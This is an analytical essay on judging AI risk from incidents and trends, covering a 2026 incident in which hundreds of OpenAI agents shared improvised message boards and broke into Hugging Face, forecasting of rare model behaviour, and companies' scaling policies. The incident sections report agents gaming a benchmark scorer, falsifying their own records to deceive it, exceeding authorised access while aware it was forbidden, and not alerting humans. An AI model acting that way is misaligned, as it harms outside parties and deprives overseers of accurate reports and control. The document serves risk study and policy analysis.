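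Experiments suggest that people tend to find near misses reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager who had cut corners on an uncrewed space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third was saved from a problem by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much higher than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. The risk felt smaller to them, even if they hadn't lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. NASA's response to the damaged seals on Challenger's boosters fits this pattern.

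*Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) describes a later study of US airline data by Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen. Airlines had fewer accidents after near misses that clearly showed how people could have died, but they did not improve after less alarming ones.

Near misses raise the estimated risk of an accident only because they are evidence of how often the safeguards fail. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* describes the belief that a run of near misses makes an accident "overdue" as a form of the gambler's fallacy.

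### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published for METR and the research group Redwood Research.

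OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages on a shared internal system, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

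Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises, but they believed the scorer would also check their methods. They spent most of their joint effort on ways to fool that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed the check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

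Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them. It classified this as the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another, which had played a large part in the attack, vetoed a plan to email a real person under false pretences. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

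There had been a precursor on 4 July, when agents put so much traffic on the same internal system that it failed. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, replaced the system with a fresh copy and resumed on 7 July. The replacement erased an earlier set of messages between agents, but by the next day new agents had found ways to communicate again. Viewed as a precursor, this was the failure of one safeguard, and it would have been useful to ask which others stood between the agents and the outside world, though that is much easier to see in hindsight.

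### How many observations is it?

A forecaster shouldn't count the 700 agents that took part as 700 separate pieces of evidence, because nearly all were copies of the same model, working on the same benchmark and reading one another's messages. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. If most agents follow once a few have started, the incident is closer to one observation of a group than to hundreds of observations of individuals.

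One observation can still justify a large update here. Agents able to carry out an attack like this had existed for only months, so almost any earlier estimate of how often they would attack an outside company deserved less weight than a year of data. A forecaster who had expected 0.1 such attacks a year should have raised that estimate to about the 0.55 in the table, or higher.

The update also depends on what the incident is an example of, and people have read it in at least three ways.

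In *Ajeya Cotra*, Patel quotes Cotra, one of the three investigators, as saying the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately and stolen the answer keys, but she was wrong about the number of agents, how much they communicated and their motive. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, and that they put so much work into falsifying their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made small false entries to test whether they could deceive the scorer.

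Cotra compared the incident with the cheating documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. She judged it to be more than halfway from that cheating to an AI takeover that starts with the AI company itself. She also thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised operation inside a company.

Cotra's surprise is informative because she follows these risks closely and hadn't expected the incident. The forecast is much weaker because it extends a line through two points that aren't comparable. The earlier one was a typical case of cheating, while the later one was far more severe than any incident previously made public. There is also no agreed scale for how close AI is to taking over. The agents made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to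 fool human investigators instead of a scorer. That is plausible, but the incident didn't test it.

Others blame the evaluation. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and given many of them impossible tasks on a shared system. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might explain why they took orders from strangers. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter wanted to retire ExploitGym because impossible tasks so reliably provoke cheating. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. On this reading, fixing the benchmark and isolating the agents properly should remove most of the risk.

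A third possibility is that current models share a disposition to cheat when they can't succeed honestly, and ExploitGym brought it out. If so, similar behaviour should appear in other models and on other tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had seen agents escape their restrictions to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues add that OpenAI's models had been improvising message boards since at least May, and that other companies' agents had done so too.

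The July incident can't show whether the cause was a bad evaluation or a common disposition, because it would be expected under either explanation. Incidents elsewhere can help distinguish the two. Suppose an observer gives the explanations equal odds, and thinks the chance of a similar incident in a differently designed test at another company is 60% under a common disposition and 20% under a bad evaluation. One such incident raises the probability of a common disposition to 75%. The cases The Decoder mentions are therefore better evidence on this point than anything the agents did at Hugging Face, although many came from tests designed to reveal misbehaviour.

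Both explanations can be partly right. The impossible tasks explain why so many agents looked for a way to cheat at the same time, but not why agents that knew the attack was out of bounds went ahead, or why none told a human. There is fairly good evidence for a shared tendency to cheat, but much weaker evidence that agents want power for its own sake, since nearly everything they did served the goal of passing a test.

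The investigation had limits that matter for this question. OpenAI restricted it to the weeks around the attack and could remove non-public information from the report. It did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern or how it had arisen in training. The investigators couldn't run the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

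### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A company would rather predict such behaviour than learn about it from an incident. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this even when no test has produced the behaviour. They measure the probability that a given query (an input to the model) produces the bad behaviour, whereas a test normally records only whether the model misbehaved. Two queries that both got a safe answer may have probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred, and the second is more worrying.

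The riskiest query in a large sample will usually be worse than the riskiest in a small one, and Jones and colleagues found that the difference follows a pattern. They convert each probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) implies that, for a wide class of distributions, the highest score among $n$ queries rises roughly linearly with $\ln n$. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in their test set and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

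In this made-up example, the first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

Risk can add up even when no single query is likely to cause harm. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

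Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

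Researchers tested whether instructions assigning a model different jobs and personalities would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

The extrapolation can fail for several reasons. With only ten points, the line depends heavily on which queries were in the test set, and the set may be too small to include the kind that causes the worst failures. The largest deployments in the study were about a thousand times the size of the test set, while real ones can be millions of times larger. Most importantly, the method assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes this assumption, and attackers who adapt to a model's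 defences will violate it. That paper and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offer better ways to estimate very small probabilities, which would improve the method's inputs but not fix this problem.

The Hugging Face incident would have violated another of the method's assumptions, that each query is separate. The method can predict how often one of many isolated agents will misbehave, but in July the agents influenced one another, and joining the attack became normal among those that found the message board. A test of 1,000 truly isolated agents would have contained no message board, so extending its results to 100,000 agents would not have accounted for this influence.

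### Why incident counts make a poor trend

It is tempting to plot the number of reported AI incidents by year and extend the curve. But the count is the product of several quantities:

$$\text{reports} = \text{agent runs} \times \text{incidents per run} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose the number of runs triples, the share of incidents that companies notice rises from 20% to 40%, and each run becomes half as risky. The number of reports then triples, even though agents have become safer. Reports can also fall when agents have become less safe, because the agents have become better at hiding what they do.

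People may notice only a small share of incidents. OpenAI did not notice a break-in involving hundreds of its own agents while it was happening. Even with the transcripts, three investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to understand one week of activity, and most incidents won't get that much attention.

The share of incidents reported depends on incentives. Pilots in the United States can report mistakes confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System and get limited protection from penalties for doing so. But Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, warns that because reporting is voluntary, changes in the number of reports do not reliably indicate changes in safety. AI companies have weaker incentives to report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected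 some of their drafting decisions but not their conclusions.

The trend also depends on what counts as one incident. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards in training in May, gained control of an internal system in June, attacked Hugging Face in July and then compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. A database could list this as one incident or four, and the choice could change the trend when the yearly totals are small. Chance alone can also make a constant rate look like a rising one. If the true rate stays constant and 12 incidents occur over two years, there is about a 19% chance that at least eight will fall in the second year, which would appear on a chart as a doubling or more.

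A company could get a more useful trend by checking a random sample of runs the same way every month and reporting incidents per thousand runs. This would keep the effort to find incidents constant, but a sample of ordinary size would miss the rarest and worst incidents.

Reports of individual incidents are more useful for finding hazards than for measuring how common they are. Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed that skilled pilots were nearly losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed following distance. The pattern was visible in reports from the whole country, though a single airline might have dismissed its few cases as isolated. Tamuz recounts that the warning didn't reach the officials who could have changed the rules, and that they acted only after several accidents.

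## When should an AI company act on an anomaly?

An AI company can sensibly take precautions against something it thinks is unlikely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. In the index example, a model scored 6 points above the trend, and the most likely explanation, at 64%, was a lasting jump. A faster slope had a probability of only 18%, but it was the most dangerous explanation because safeguards planned on the old trend would arrive too late. Whether the company should prepare for a faster slope depends on how much the preparation would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

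### How likely does a danger have to be?

Let $p$ be the probability of the danger, $C$ the cost of a precaution, and $L$ the loss that the precaution would prevent if the danger is real. A company that takes the precaution pays $C$ either way. A company that doesn't take it loses $pL$ on average. So the precaution is worth taking when $pL$ is greater than $C$, or:

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose bringing the safeguards forward costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 if growth has sped up. The company should then act if the probability of a speed-up is above 1/50, or 2%. Its estimate of 18% is nine times that threshold, so it should act even though it thinks there is an 82% chance that growth hasn't sped up.

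The same evidence can justify one precaution and not another. The costs and losses here are made up, and the probabilities come from the index example:

| Precaution | Danger | Cost | Loss prevented | Bar | Probability | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test the model on a second index | Measurement fault | 0.1 | 2 | 5% | 16% | Yes |
| Bring safeguards forward | Faster slope | 1 | 50 | 2% | 18% | Yes |
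| Stop training for several months | Faster slope | 20 | A further 50 | 40% | 18% | No |

The last row includes only harm that the safeguards would have missed. If stopping would prevent just 10 more units of harm, the losses from stopping would be greater than the harm prevented, even if the danger were certain.

Nobody knows these losses precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. If bringing the safeguards forward prevented a loss of only 10, the bar would be 10%, and the company should still act on a probability of 18%. It matters more whose losses the company counts. The precaution delays the company's sales and takes up staff time, while most of the harm would fall on other people. If the company counts only a tenth of the loss of 50, its bar rises from 2% to 20%, and it won't act at 18%. This is a good reason for outsiders to have some say in the rule.

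The formula also leads to strange conclusions when the possible loss is enormous. If $L$ is 5 million, the bar for acting is a probability of one in 5 million, and almost any odd result would justify almost any precaution. Forecasters can't estimate probabilities that small. A company in this position does better to compare precautions with one another and spend its money where it would reduce the risk most.

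### When waiting is better

Suppose the company could instead wait six months for the next model, which would show for certain whether growth had sped up. If it hadn't, the company would save the cost of the precaution. If it had, the company would lose a share $w$ of the 50 units during the wait and then have to pay for the precaution anyway. Waiting is better if:

$$p\,(wL + C) < C$$

With a probability of 18%, this is true only if $w$ is below about 9%. Even that threshold overstates the case for waiting, because the next model's result wouldn't be conclusive. In the earlier calculation, the chance that growth hadn't sped up was still more than one in three after a second residual of +10.

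Waiting looks even worse if the company can undo the precaution. If it could cancel after six months and recover 80% of the cost, acting now would cost 0.34 units on average instead of 1. Waiting would then be better only if $w$ were below about 2%. Waiting makes more sense for decisions that nobody can undo. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can't get them back once people have copied them, and it loses little by waiting for a second measurement first.

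### The cost of false alarms

A company that acts whenever the probability is exactly 2% will be wrong 49 times out of 50. The formula already includes the cost of those 49 wasted precautions, but not their effect on the people who have to respond to the next one. If each false alarm also does damage $K$ to the company's credibility, the bar becomes:

$$p > \frac{C+K}{L+K}$$

If $K$ is 2, the threshold for bringing the safeguards forward rises from 2% to about 6%. If $K$ is 10, it rises to 18%, and acting and waiting become about equally good choices in the example. A company can keep $K$ small by making its first responses routine. Few people lose faith in a company because it re-tested a model, but a mistaken public warning of runaway progress would damage its credibility much more.

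### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven progress

Companies' published rules rarely state a probability. The closest thing to a rule about trends is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The first wording in the table comes from the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic changed the wording on 2 April, five days before announcing Mythos Preview, and again in the July version.

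| Version | Anthropic has reached the threshold if |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without AI's help |
| 3.4, July | Progress is also twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI |

The last two versions add that AI must plausibly be a large part of the reason. In April the threshold required only that the trend *could* lead to even greater acceleration, but since July it has required that this seem *likely*. Anthropic would also reach the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

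The July change can make a large difference. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 15 points a year. As the easy ideas run out, the rate would fall to 8 points without AI, but AI's help raises it to 16. The company has reached the April threshold, because 16 is twice 8. To reach the July threshold, it would need 30, twice the earlier rate. Anthropic explained that the trend may continue if other causes keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, and that it wants to detect the start of a runaway loop. That aim is coherent, but under the July wording AI could be responsible for half of all progress without the company reaching the threshold.

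The same example shows a gap in Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic's test was whether its models were improving faster overall. If they weren't, Anthropic could be reasonably sure that AI wasn't speeding up its research, and if they were, it would look for the cause. But in the example, overall progress rises only from 15 points to 16, so a company that had reached the April threshold would still have passed the test. The July wording removed this mismatch by changing the threshold rather than the test.

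A trend can therefore clear a model under Anthropic's policy, but it can't trigger action by itself. The AECI showed an acceleration in April, so Anthropic had to rely on judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, talked to staff, watched how they used Mythos Preview, and decided that it was below the threshold. Anthropic said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

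Anthropic wouldn't have to stop even if a model were over the threshold. It must get an outside review of any risk report on such a model if the public version leaves out important evidence. It promises to delay development if necessary when it has such a model, or will soon, and clearly no competitor is close. It makes the same promise for when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Its earlier policy had what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the change broke promises that people had relied on. An insider's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right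 to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on test results. It sets "High" and "Critical" levels of ability for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A single result above a preset score on certain tests is enough to start a review. A group of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group then judges the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide what to do.

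For OpenAI, a trend matters only at the Critical level of self-improvement. A model can reach that level by producing a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. This is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI could confirm it only after months of fast progress, and calls it a lagging indicator. The alternative, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist.

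Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, uses early-warning evaluations. For each dangerous ability, the company defines a critical level and sets an alert threshold below it to give itself time to prepare. A single result above the alert threshold triggers action. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google judged that the model hadn't reached the critical level, but sped up its work on safeguards.

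The gap between the two levels depends on the trend. If ability grows by 15 points a year and the company runs its tests every three months, the gap has to be about 4 points, plus a margin for scatter in the results. If growth doubles, the gap has to be about 8 points. If the company doesn't notice that growth has sped up, the alert can come too late even if every test is accurate. Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer for similar reasons, but dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

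### ASL-3: acting without proof

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a clear case of a company acting on a danger it hadn't confirmed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed it to use its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 could seriously help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore released Opus 4 with stronger protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), including filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

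This fits the action rule well. The filters use some computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, but the possible loss was very large, so even a small probability of it justified them. A definite answer would also have taken a long time. Almost eleven months later, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crossed its threshold for helping amateurs make known weapons, and kept strong safeguards on it.

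Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. Eight days before the release, it decided that ASL-3 security need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a few employees stealing the model were unlikely to cause that. The argument is reasonable, but a security standard doesn't strongly bind a company that can change it a week before having to meet it.

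Under the 2026 policy, a model reaches the AI research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it meets the definition. The 2025 standard instead required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. Anthropic would have struggled to show this for Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the model had passed nearly all the research tasks once used to rule out danger and the trend had bent upwards.

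### A restriction that no policy required

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview was very capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. It then decided not to release the model to the public, and instead gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. These steps were Anthropic's most visible response to the model, and they had little to do with the AECI.

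The main reason was that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers during testing. Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox bugs into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview could do this very reliably in a simplified test. These demonstrations were enough to show that the model could help attackers, so Anthropic didn't need to know the slope of a trend.

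Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said the policy had not required the restriction. The company restricted access on its own judgement. That was probably the right decision, because it could widen access later but couldn't undo attacks made with a public model. About two months later, it released Claude Fable 5 for general use. One downside of the restriction was that defenders outside the chosen group had to wait for a tool that could have found flaws in their own systems.

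### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision was about how the model behaved. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

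Test results triggered this decision, but OpenAI set the standard and judged whether the model met it. The company didn't need to know whether the bad results reflected a lasting problem with its training methods or a flaw in one model. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so it had recent evidence of what a badly behaved model could do. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

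### METR's review of the February risk report

A company can also reach the right decision for poor reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic's risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and found the evidence inadequate. It objected to the staff survey and to the neglect of partial automation, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 18 people, the size of April's, one answer is over 5% of the total.

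METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic was therefore right about the risk without having shown it, so the good outcome is weak evidence that its decision was sound.

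METR recommended larger surveys, more detailed answer options and evidence that could give earlier warning. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, included some evidence of this kind. Anthropic had polled 130 research staff in March, and the median answer matched the fourfold productivity gain reported in April, although the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

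Anthropic also examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. That difference is only about two standard errors, and an AI did the judging. But research judgement is one of the main things people still contribute, so an improvement in models' judgement could give warning before progress speeds up.

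### "May imminently meet"

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. It added a warning in an amended filing on 2 November, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Based on internal measurements and its expectations for the next generation of models, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. It also admitted that it had not noticed a large speed-up in its research in time, and that this could happen again.

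The day after METR published its November assessment, Cotra compared the findings with the July policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

METR's main estimate, 1.9 times the old rate, was just below the July policy's threshold of 2. Given the error bars, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. A company that acts only when its best estimate reaches 2 would still be waiting, while one that acts when it can't rule out a doubling would already have acted. Anthropic had acted on that kind of uncertainty with ASL-3. The July policy also requires further acceleration to seem likely. Cotra expected the acceleration to compound, although she noted that AI's help would have to keep growing just to sustain the new pace.

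Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic amended its filing again to say that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic had said in a system card dated the day before that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build, which the words "observe or expect" in its policy allow. This is the only decision described here in which a trend was the main trigger, and it came seven months after Mythos Preview's surprising score.

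IT之家 adds that sceptics may see the warning as advertising, since a company also uses its filing to attract investors. One drawback of leaving such announcements to the company is that even a sincere warning can look like a sales pitch.

### The case against reacting quickly

One argument against reacting quickly is that early evidence is poor. A one-off jump could have produced much of Anthropic's slope ratio in April, and automatic tests for acceleration give frequent false alarms. A company that stopped training whenever such a test went off would stop often and learn to ignore the test.

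Competition is a stronger objection. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful companies pause while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reports that an executive made the same point to TIME when the company dropped its old pledge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

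If rivals would soon build the same model, stopping might prevent only 5 of the 50 units of loss. Stopping itself loses 20 units, so under the action rule it would then never be worthwhile, however likely the danger. But most precautions, such as monitoring agents, securing weights or paying for an outside review, reduce the risk from a company's own models even if no other company takes them. The competition argument is therefore a reason not to stop alone, but a poor reason to put off the cheaper precautions. It also suits any company that wants to keep going, so outsiders should ask for evidence that rivals are close.

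### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

One answer to the competition problem is to make all AI companies slow down together. In June Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for leading developers in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

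A wait of 60 to 90 days would be too short to show whether a trend had changed. If growth has risen from 15 to 29 points a year, the extra growth over that period is between 2.3 and 3.5 points, and public ECI scores scatter by about 3 points. The wait would be more useful for studying the new model itself. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, so a thorough outside investigation could just fit within 90 days.

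A company that waited alone could fall behind. Time horizons are doubling about every 110 days, so a rival's would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 during the wait. The company should fall behind by less than this, because it could keep doing research with its older models. If the law covered every leading developer, none would fall behind the others, though they could still fall behind companies in countries without such a law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control.

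A fixed wait also helps with anomalies because it would apply to every much stronger model. Nobody would first have to decide whether the latest score was scatter, a jump or a faster slope. People would still argue about what "much stronger" means, but they could settle that in advance.

### What to write down in advance

A useful rule links possible results to particular precautions before anyone has seen the results. The index example gives a simple version. Bringing safeguards forward has a bar of 2% and stopping training has a bar of 40%, and the earlier calculations give the probability of a faster slope after each result:

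| Result | Probability of a faster slope | Safeguards | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model 6 points above the trend | 18% | Bring forward | Continue |
| Second model 1 point above | Under 1% | Return to the old schedule | Continue |
| Second model 6 points above | 6% | Keep the new schedule | Continue |
| Second model 8 points above | 21% | Keep the new schedule | Continue |
| Second model 10 points above | 63% | Keep the new schedule | Stop |

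The second row matters as much as the last because a company will be more reluctant to adopt a precaution if it has no rule for lifting it. The rule must also define what counts as a comparable second model. Without that definition, the April alarm would have been cancelled as soon as Opus 4.7, a smaller model, fell on the old trend line.

The company should fix the index, the old growth rate and the breakpoint in advance, since in April the choice of breakpoint alone more than doubled Anthropic's slope ratio. It should also count the publication deadline from a date that others can verify. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of *determining* that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public learned about its risks. Counting from the first day of wide internal use would leave less room for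 delay.

Early, easy-to-measure thresholds would help too, because with only one high threshold, a company has to choose between declaring an emergency and doing nothing new. In March 2025 Anthropic set separate thresholds for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and AI that could dramatically speed up progress. The 2026 versions of its policy dropped the first as a threshold for automated research, although Anthropic says adding earlier thresholds with lighter precautions may be sensible.

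No list will cover every danger, as the missing cyber threshold showed, so the rule should name someone who can restrict a model for a reason not on the list. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Outside reviewers can challenge these decisions only if they see the unreleased models and internal estimates that insiders use.

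Companies will need to correct their rules, and the July change to Anthropic's threshold fixed a real ambiguity. But a company could agree to apply new wording only to models it starts training afterwards. Under that rule, Anthropic would have judged Mythos Preview by the February wording, and a change made five days before the announcement would not have raised questions.
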